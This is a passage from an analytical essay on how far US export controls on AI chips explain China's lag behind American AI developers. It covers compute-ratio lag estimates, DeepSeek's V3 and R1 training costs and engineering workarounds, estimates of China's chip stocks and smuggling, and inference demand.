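Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing the actual gap with the gap that would have existed without them. Comparing the gap before and after the controls doesn't work. Chow recalls that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead in late 2022, when the controls began. If the lead has since fallen to a few months, it is much more likely that other things changed at the same time than that the controls helped China catch up.

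Chinese companies have less money, which would leave them behind even if they could buy any chip they wanted. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, while the American companies' plans average more than $160 billion each. But the controls also affect spending, because companies budget for chips they expect to be able to get. Talent explains less of the gap, since Chinese researchers have made up as much as half of those represented at a leading AI conference.

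Several other factors make the gap smaller than a shortage of chips would suggest. One is distillation, in which a developer trains on a stronger model's answers and so gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train that model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible, since the safeguards on the public versions of American models would give a copier fewer useful answers about such work. The House committees think that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying. Brookings disagrees, saying that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations, including ways to process long texts with less compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation took place, so outsiders can only guess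 at its effect on the gap.

Published research helps followers too. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, a successful product shows competitors which approaches are worth trying. Followers can therefore skip many experiments that would have failed, which saves compute.

The controls have also leaked. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Renting chips abroad was legal and mattered more for K3. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in its development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information. A small gap under leaky controls is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

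Finally, export controls act slowly because chips bought before a ban keep working. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of chips that grow 2.5-fold a year, and one stops importing. It would have 40% as much compute as the other after one year, 16% after two, and about 6% after three. Chinese companies never stopped importing completely, so they fell behind in compute more gradually. Models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence about the controls' full effect.

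### A simple model of the lag

A short calculation shows how much difference the chips could make. Let R be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let G be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If ability depends only on effective compute and both countries have equally good methods, China today is where the United States was t years ago, when American effective compute was smaller by a factor of R. That means G^t = R, so

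t = ln R / ln G

Suppose developers use four times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient. Then G, the combined yearly growth, is 12. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, the lag is about 11 months. If it has three times as much, the lag is about 5 months. Controls that raised the compute ratio from 3 to 10 would then account for about 6 of the 11 months.

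Hardware now appears to be growing less than fourfold a year. Bogaart and colleagues found that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If methods still improve threefold a year, G is 7.5 (2.5 × 3) and every lag gets longer.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute (R) | Lag if G = 12 | Lag if G = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 7 months |
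| 5 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 7 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 27 months |

Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so R is about 7. This excludes the chips Chinese companies rented abroad. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. Including that compute lowers R to about 5 and gives a predicted lag of 8 to 10 months. The measured lag is somewhat shorter, as one would expect if distillation and published research help Chinese developers.

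The result depends most on what the ratio would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. If it were 3, controls that raised it to 5 would have added about three months to the lag by late 2026. If Chinese companies couldn't have afforded to get the ratio below 5 anyway, the controls would have added nothing. If they would have matched American spending, the controls would explain the whole lag. An effect of a few months seems to me to fit these figures best, but the calculation can't rule out either extreme.

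The model also treats each country as one developer. A Chinese company can put most of its chips into a single training run while an American rival spreads a larger stock over many products, which makes the compute ratio for that run smaller than the national ratio. DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 drew attention to another weak assumption, that both countries use compute equally well. If Chinese methods were twice as efficient, a compute ratio of 10 would produce the same lag as a ratio of 5.

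Because the formula uses a logarithm, each extra month of lead requires a bigger increase in the chip advantage than the last. The lead of 12 to 24 months that supporters of denial expect would require an R of 12 to 144 if G is 12, or about 8 to 56 if G is 7.5. The lower end is within reach if the leaks close. The upper end would require China to have very few chips, or distillation and published research to stop helping it, or AI research to speed up for whoever is ahead.

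### What happened after the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule offers a partial test, since it restricted one source of compute on a known date. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November, two days after BIS announced the rule, that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop with less compute. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centres. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Wu's statement suggests that Chinese spending depends partly on access to chips, and therefore that the controls cause at least some of the gap in investment.

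Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot may keep some of that compute, because data centres abroad may still get licences to serve it.

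Z.ai had already missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of the sources said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Those safeguards came before the chip rule. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) dates the escalation to April, when the White House issued a memorandum on distillation and American companies began to coordinate their defences. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, when most of the training should have been finished, so it can hardly have caused the missed target. Z.ai next hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Only that further delay would be evidence about the effect of the chip controls.

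Moonshot faces limits on both its chips and its access to models it can distill. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), the company began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If Kimi K4 is late, it will be hard to tell whether Moonshot lacked chips or good answers to copy. Tencent's statement is easier to interpret because Lau blamed only a lack of compute.

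Chinese executives may have reasons to exaggerate the effect of the controls. In January 2026, when figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai blamed chip controls for China's poor chances of catching up, one analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). But a listed company usually has little to gain from telling investors that its next product will be late. Some of the disruption is also visible outside the companies. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia.

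In the model above, losing 30% of China's compute would add about two months to the national lag. Adding that to a gap of four to eight months makes the forecast of nine months plausible. The effect on individual companies could be much larger. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were best placed because they had invested early in data centres inside China, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. Chinese companies also faced new constraints besides the rule. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing was holding up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong, so delays in 2027 will partly reflect decisions made in China.

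## What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models showed

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, provides the best-known reason to doubt that American and Chinese developers use compute equally well. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its own tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before answering and did about as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors around the world sold technology shares, CTV News reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had trained both models on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls, so the releases also raised the question of whether the controls were achieving anything.

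### The chips and the cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. Nvidia could sell it to China until BIS rewrote the rule in late 2023.

R1 is V3 with further training by reinforcement learning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics or coding problem, and a program checked them. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on an American mathematics competition without human-written solutions to imitate.

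DeepSeek published R1's cost in September 2025, and the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the details. The table combines these details with the figures for V3.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
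| R1, including the preparation of training examples | 46,000 | $92,000 |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would average about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of the H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek's own count of operations is slightly higher and gives 39%. Both figures are close to the 40% that an H100 reaches in practice, so DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

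This check can't confirm how much text DeepSeek used. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1's release, that outsiders can verify the size of a published model but not the number of tokens used to train it. Even if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, training would have cost only about $11 million.

The bigger problem is that the $5.6 million is only a notional rental charge for the final training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million. All 50,000 could supply V3's chip-hours in less than three days, leaving a great deal of compute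 for experiments during the rest of the year. Outside estimates of V3's cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies challenged the figure on other grounds, alleging that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had been extracting capabilities from American models since 2024, and that this had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. If the agencies are right, the number of chip-hours could still be accurate, but some of V3's ability would have come from compute that American companies had paid for.

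### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

A model of V3's size has to be split across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The links between chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second on the H800, compared with 900 on the H100 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so DeepSeek designed the model and its training software around the H800's slower links.

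V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its 671 billion parameters belong to small networks called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every parameter for every token. But the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. On DeepSeek's cluster, these transfers took about as long as the computing, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

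DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, handles two batches of data together, so that the chips compute on one batch while the network carries data for the other. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, because the links between servers had less than a third of the bandwidth of those inside a server. It avoided splitting single multiplications among several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links. These workarounds required DeepSeek's engineers to write specialised low-level code and reserve some of each chip's processing units for moving data.

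Most of V3's arithmetic used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory needed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can cause many small ones to be lost to rounding. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that a large number affected only its own group, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training produced.

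V3's compressed attention memory helps mainly when the model is in use. As a model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token to avoid recomputing it. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

Only the workarounds for slow links were clearly prompted, at least partly, by the controls. A model that needs a tenth of the arithmetic or a seventh of the memory is cheaper to run on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had reason to build one without the controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the idea for the compressed memory came from a young researcher who had studied how attention methods were evolving and thought of designing an alternative.

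Others give chip scarcity more of the credit. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found more efficient attention methods "because they had less compute to work with". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compute efficiency after the 2022 controls, with more emphasis on compressing models and reducing the compute needed to run them. The timing fits Burke's explanation, but Chinese companies were also releasing more models for customers to run on their own machines, which could have caused the same shift.

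### Whether V3 and R1 showed that the controls had failed

The argument that the controls failed is that they were supposed to keep Chinese developers well behind, yet DeepSeek came close to the frontier on a small budget. Amodei replied that V3 was about as good as American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its low cost was normal for a model released that much later. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year.

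If Sonnet cost $30 million and the cost of matching it fell fourfold a year, an equally good model would cost about $9.5 million ten months later. Amodei thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet by the equivalent of at least a factor of two in compute, which lowers the expected cost to $4.7 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. This estimate depends heavily on the rate of decline. At the 1.68-fold yearly decline that Amodei's former team at OpenAI estimated in 2020, the expected cost would be $9.7 million, and V3 would look unusually cheap. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, but he had access to cost figures that outsiders lacked. At either rate, V3's saving was far smaller than the hundredfold suggested by comparing $6 million with billions.

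Another reply is that the controls had not really been tested, because DeepSeek got its chips while they were legal. High-Flyer was one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips when the restrictions began, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reported that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the rules covered them. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the controls were never designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could stop a company from getting a million, because purchases worth tens of billions of dollars are hard to hide.

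This defence works for the 2023 rule but not for the 2022 one. The 2022 rule was already in force when Nvidia designed the H800, and it was meant to make training harder by limiting the speed of links between powerful chips. DeepSeek trained a strong model on H800s anyway, so the limit on links was tested and did not stop a capable team. V3 is much weaker evidence about a ban on chips with fast arithmetic, because each H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100s American companies could use.

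The controls affected DeepSeek even before 2025. In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek had just released V2, a model so cheap to run that it set off a price war in China, so he was well placed to judge how far good engineering could replace chips.

### Who gains from efficiency

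Amodei's larger argument is that efficiency makes chips more valuable. He says that when a better method saves developers money, they still spend as much as before or more, because a better model is worth so much to them. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. When both sides use the same methods, the ratio of their computing power stays the same but the absolute gap widens. If each chip can do twice as much, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 100,000, while a company with 10,000 gains only 10,000. Each chip that the controls keep out of China then deprives it of more computing power than before.

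The critics' best reply is that the two countries may not be equally efficient. A developer with plenty of chips can tolerate waste that one with few chips has to remove. Liang appears to have argued this to investors in 2026, according to a leaked transcript that The Low Down translated in part and that he has not confirmed. In it, he says of American companies and cost control that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". He was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress DeepSeek's strengths.

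Two years earlier, Liang had said almost the opposite about China as a whole. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of four times as much. They also had fewer chips. So scarcity had not made Chinese developers more efficient in general by mid-2024, although DeepSeek was trying to close the gap.

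Suppose American developers have five times as much compute as Chinese developers and effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If Chinese developers still needed four times as much compute for the same result, the effective ratio would be 20 and the lag formula would put them about 18 months behind. If they needed only half as much, the ratio would be 2.5 and the lag between five and six months. The measured lag of four to eight months suggests that the fourfold disadvantage has disappeared, though distillation would also make Chinese developers look more efficient than they are.

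Amodei seems to be right about methods that anyone can copy. Skill at running a particular cluster spreads more slowly, so Chinese developers may keep some cost advantage. But to make up for having a fifth as many chips, they would have to be five times as efficient as American developers and stay that way, while publishing many of their best ideas.

Efficiency may matter more for winning customers than for building the most capable models. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. A buyer with such tasks has little reason to pay for the best model. This limits what an American lead in compute can achieve commercially, though it does not contradict Amodei, whose argument is about who builds the most capable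 models.

### DeepSeek's turn to Huawei

In 2026 DeepSeek began preparing to depend less on Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a meeting with investors in which Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, almost eight times the number that trained V3. Larger internet companies got more, and Liang said they needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". His main reason for buying from Huawei was to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek was still getting restricted American chips in 2026, and preferred them.

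Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, put more weight on necessity. They write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, one of its newer models, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

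Serving a finished model is easier than training one. Feng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chips did well at inference but struggled with training. That same month, a team led by Huawei was reported to have used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for the later training stages of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Those stages can be a small part of the work. Turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3.

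TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. A strong V5 would show that a Chinese company can train a leading model mainly on Chinese chips, which V3 and R1 could not show because DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia chips. A late or weak V5 would be harder to interpret, since the cause could be slow chips, too few chips or unready software.

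## How much computing power China can use, and what the shortage limits

DeepSeek trained V3 on a tiny fraction of the AI chips that Chinese companies could use. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. That is plenty for training one good model, but much less adequate for serving hundreds of millions of users, running agents and trying out new methods at the same time.

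### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
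| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. It includes almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, though it is unclear how close its chips come to their rated speed in practice.

A Chinese government speech, linked by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside the country.

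Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases came to almost 300,000, and Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade. It also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each might sell. The similarity of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, is reassuring, but both methods rely on guesses about unreported sales.

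Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, think that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B200s, which each draw about 2 kilowatts and have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, they would be equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s.

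Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships one. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Ordinary servers account for part of the gap, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these servers at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would buy about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for earlier years gives 1.2 million, so the two estimates may be compatible.

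Rented compute is the most uncertain part of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies don't disclose how much Chinese customers use. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) attributes the 30% share used earlier in the lag calculation to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%.

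Before the remote-access rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. That growth now looks unlikely. According to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), Oracle had already pulled out of a five-year, $7 billion lease before BIS announced the rule, after American officials objected. The lease would have given Tencent about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia.

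In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino also reached 2.8 million, by estimating the work that China's chips had to do. He estimated that inference kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock, which required 431,000 if 55% of the available inference capacity was in use at any time. Training and research needed another 128,000. He then multiplied the total by five, because he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China had bought were working at a given moment. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million, so his result only weakly confirms Zakaria's count.

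These totals go out of date quickly. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest sites had capacity equal to about 12 million H100s in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million. If China had 10% of that, as Epoch AI's later figures suggest, the chips inside the country were equivalent to about 4.4 million H100s.

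### How enforcement could change the gap

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power in late 2026 range from about 5 to 1, if the chips China rents count as Chinese, to 9 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the higher figure. Rhodium Group projected the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. In its first scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its second, the US government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

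| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

Doubling the ratio from 6 to 12 would add three to four months to the lag between American and Chinese models, by the formula used earlier. Strict enforcement makes the most difference in 2030 if China's own chip production falls short. If production grows fast, the ratio is 5 with strict enforcement and 3 without it, so strict enforcement adds about three months or less to the lag. Rhodium Group expects a policy between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

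### Why inference needs more chips than one training run

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China's total supports his claim for a single training run. A run with a hundred times V3's chip-hours would occupy about 116,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 4% of the national total of 2.8 million. The developer would still have to gather suitable chips in one place.

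A developer also needs chips for the experiments that help it decide what to train. Huxiu reports that people at Moonshot were shocked when the American researcher Nathan Lambert told them, half-jokingly, that an ordinary OpenAI researcher might have several thousand H100-equivalents to use. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

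Corvino estimates that inference accounts for more than three quarters of the minimum compute China needs.

Each token that a model reads or writes takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. An H100 running at 30% of its rated 989 trillion operations a second can process about 4,000 tokens a second, or 346 million a day. A million H100s could process about 350 trillion tokens a day. This is an upper bound for 16-bit arithmetic at that level of use, and 8-bit arithmetic could raise it.

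Memory speed often keeps the real number far lower. To write one token for one user, the chips have to fetch 37 gigabytes of parameters from memory, at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for only about 90 tokens a second. Operators can produce more by answering many users in one batch, so that a single fetch serves several of them, but each user usually waits longer for an answer. SemiAnalysis lists large batches among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to scarce chips.

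A model stores data about each user's earlier text, and batching does not reduce how much of it the model has to read for each user. With a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 has to read 7 gigabytes of this data to write each new token. That limits an H100 to about 480 tokens a second, however large the batch, and a million H100s to about 41 trillion tokens a day. A short chat has much less stored data, so arithmetic speed matters more.

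The conversion from chips to tokens is very uncertain, as Corvino's assumptions in ChinaTalk show. He uses 0.8 million tokens per H100-equivalent per hour for business customers, but his figures for casual users imply about 12.5 million. A million H100-equivalents would produce 19 trillion tokens a day at the first rate and 300 trillion at the second.

Ordinary chat uses far less than even the lower figure. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, according to Huxiu. At the 1,000 tokens a day that Corvino assumes for a casual user, they would use about 0.2 trillion tokens a day. Agents use many more tokens because they work for hours and keep rereading long files. If each agent used 10 million tokens a day, 41 trillion would be enough for about 4 million agents in a country of 1.4 billion people.

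Demand is also growing faster than supply. Corvino estimates that global token use grows about fivefold a year. If Chinese use grew that fast during 2026, and Chinese companies kept as many chips idle as before, they would need 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

The H20's fast memory complicates the claim that the controls mainly limit inference. The chip reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so by the memory calculation above, China's 1.5 million H20s could generate about 74 trillion tokens a day from long documents. That is almost twice as many as a million H100s could generate, even though the H20 is slow at arithmetic. Until April 2025, then, the controls limited China's capacity for arithmetic much more than its capacity to generate text.

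The H200 would help with both. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The 600,000 H200s that Beijing was holding up in Hong Kong would have added 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

The remote-access rule, by contrast, affects training directly. Huxiu describes companies training models abroad and bringing the finished weights home to serve users, although ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs. If these companies now have to train in China, they must take chips from inference or buy more.

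### Signs of a shortage

Chinese companies have begun to ration access to their models. On 19 July 2026, three days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new members because requests had nearly reached the limit of its clusters. Sudden success could force any company to do this, so DeepSeek's announcement in April is stronger evidence of a shortage. The company said that a lack of high-end compute limited the service it could offer for V4-Pro and that prices would fall once Huawei's new systems arrived in quantity. Huxiu reports that inference was taking compute from training across the industry and that developers were raising prices.

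A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, while SMIC's factories were running at 98% of capacity. China does seem to have enough buildings to put chips in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in AI computing power.

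High chip prices in China are harder to interpret because they reflect worldwide demand as well as the export controls. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300s in China had reached $2.8 million by early November (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). But AI chips were scarce everywhere for much of 2026, and Contrary Research found that even the four-year-old H100 was becoming more expensive to rent.

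The weeks after the remote-access rule are a better comparison. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia chips and falling prices to rent them. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. This is what one would expect if the rule had cut Chinese customers off from chips they wanted, but it is too early to know how much of the surplus the rule caused.

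China also has chips that nobody is using. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes a Shanghai computing executive, Zheng Zheng, who said in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". The idle chips are often the wrong model, in the wrong region or free at the wrong time. Local governments and companies announced more than 500 computing centres in 2023 and 2024. Huxiu says many sat idle because they held old or scattered chips that could not work together on a large model. Better planning could have avoided some of this waste, so the controls don't explain the whole shortage.

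### Chinese models on American chips

A company that publishes its model can let others supply the chips for inference. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). The remote-access rule still allows an American provider to run a downloaded Chinese model for its own customers.

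Huxiu cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. Moonshot has arranged to share revenue with American cloud companies that host its K3 model. Much of the work of running Chinese models for users abroad happens on American-owned chips, so the models' popularity there is poor evidence that China has enough compute.

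Publishing models only partly makes up for the shortage. Moonshot has to share the income with the companies that host its models, and its researchers get no extra chips for experiments. Publishing also does little for users inside China, whom Chinese companies serve mainly from domestic data centres. It matters for the American lead because the controls can leave a Chinese developer short of compute at home while its models win customers in the United States.

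## Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

So far, the controls seem to have helped Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, but left Huawei with fewer and weaker AI chips than it could otherwise have made. People who want to keep China dependent on US chips argue that the controls give Huawei and other Chinese suppliers extra customers and money, but the controls also cut those suppliers off from foreign factories, chipmaking machines and memory chips.

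### How withholding technology can help or hurt a rival industry

The controls affect Chinese companies differently depending on their place in the supply chain. A ban on American AI chips helps a Chinese chip designer by removing its strongest competitor. A ban on manufacturing the designer's chips in Taiwan hurts the designer but sends its orders to a factory in China. A ban on foreign chipmaking machines hurts that factory but brings customers to Chinese toolmakers. Washington has imposed all three bans, so nobody can work out their overall effect from theory alone.

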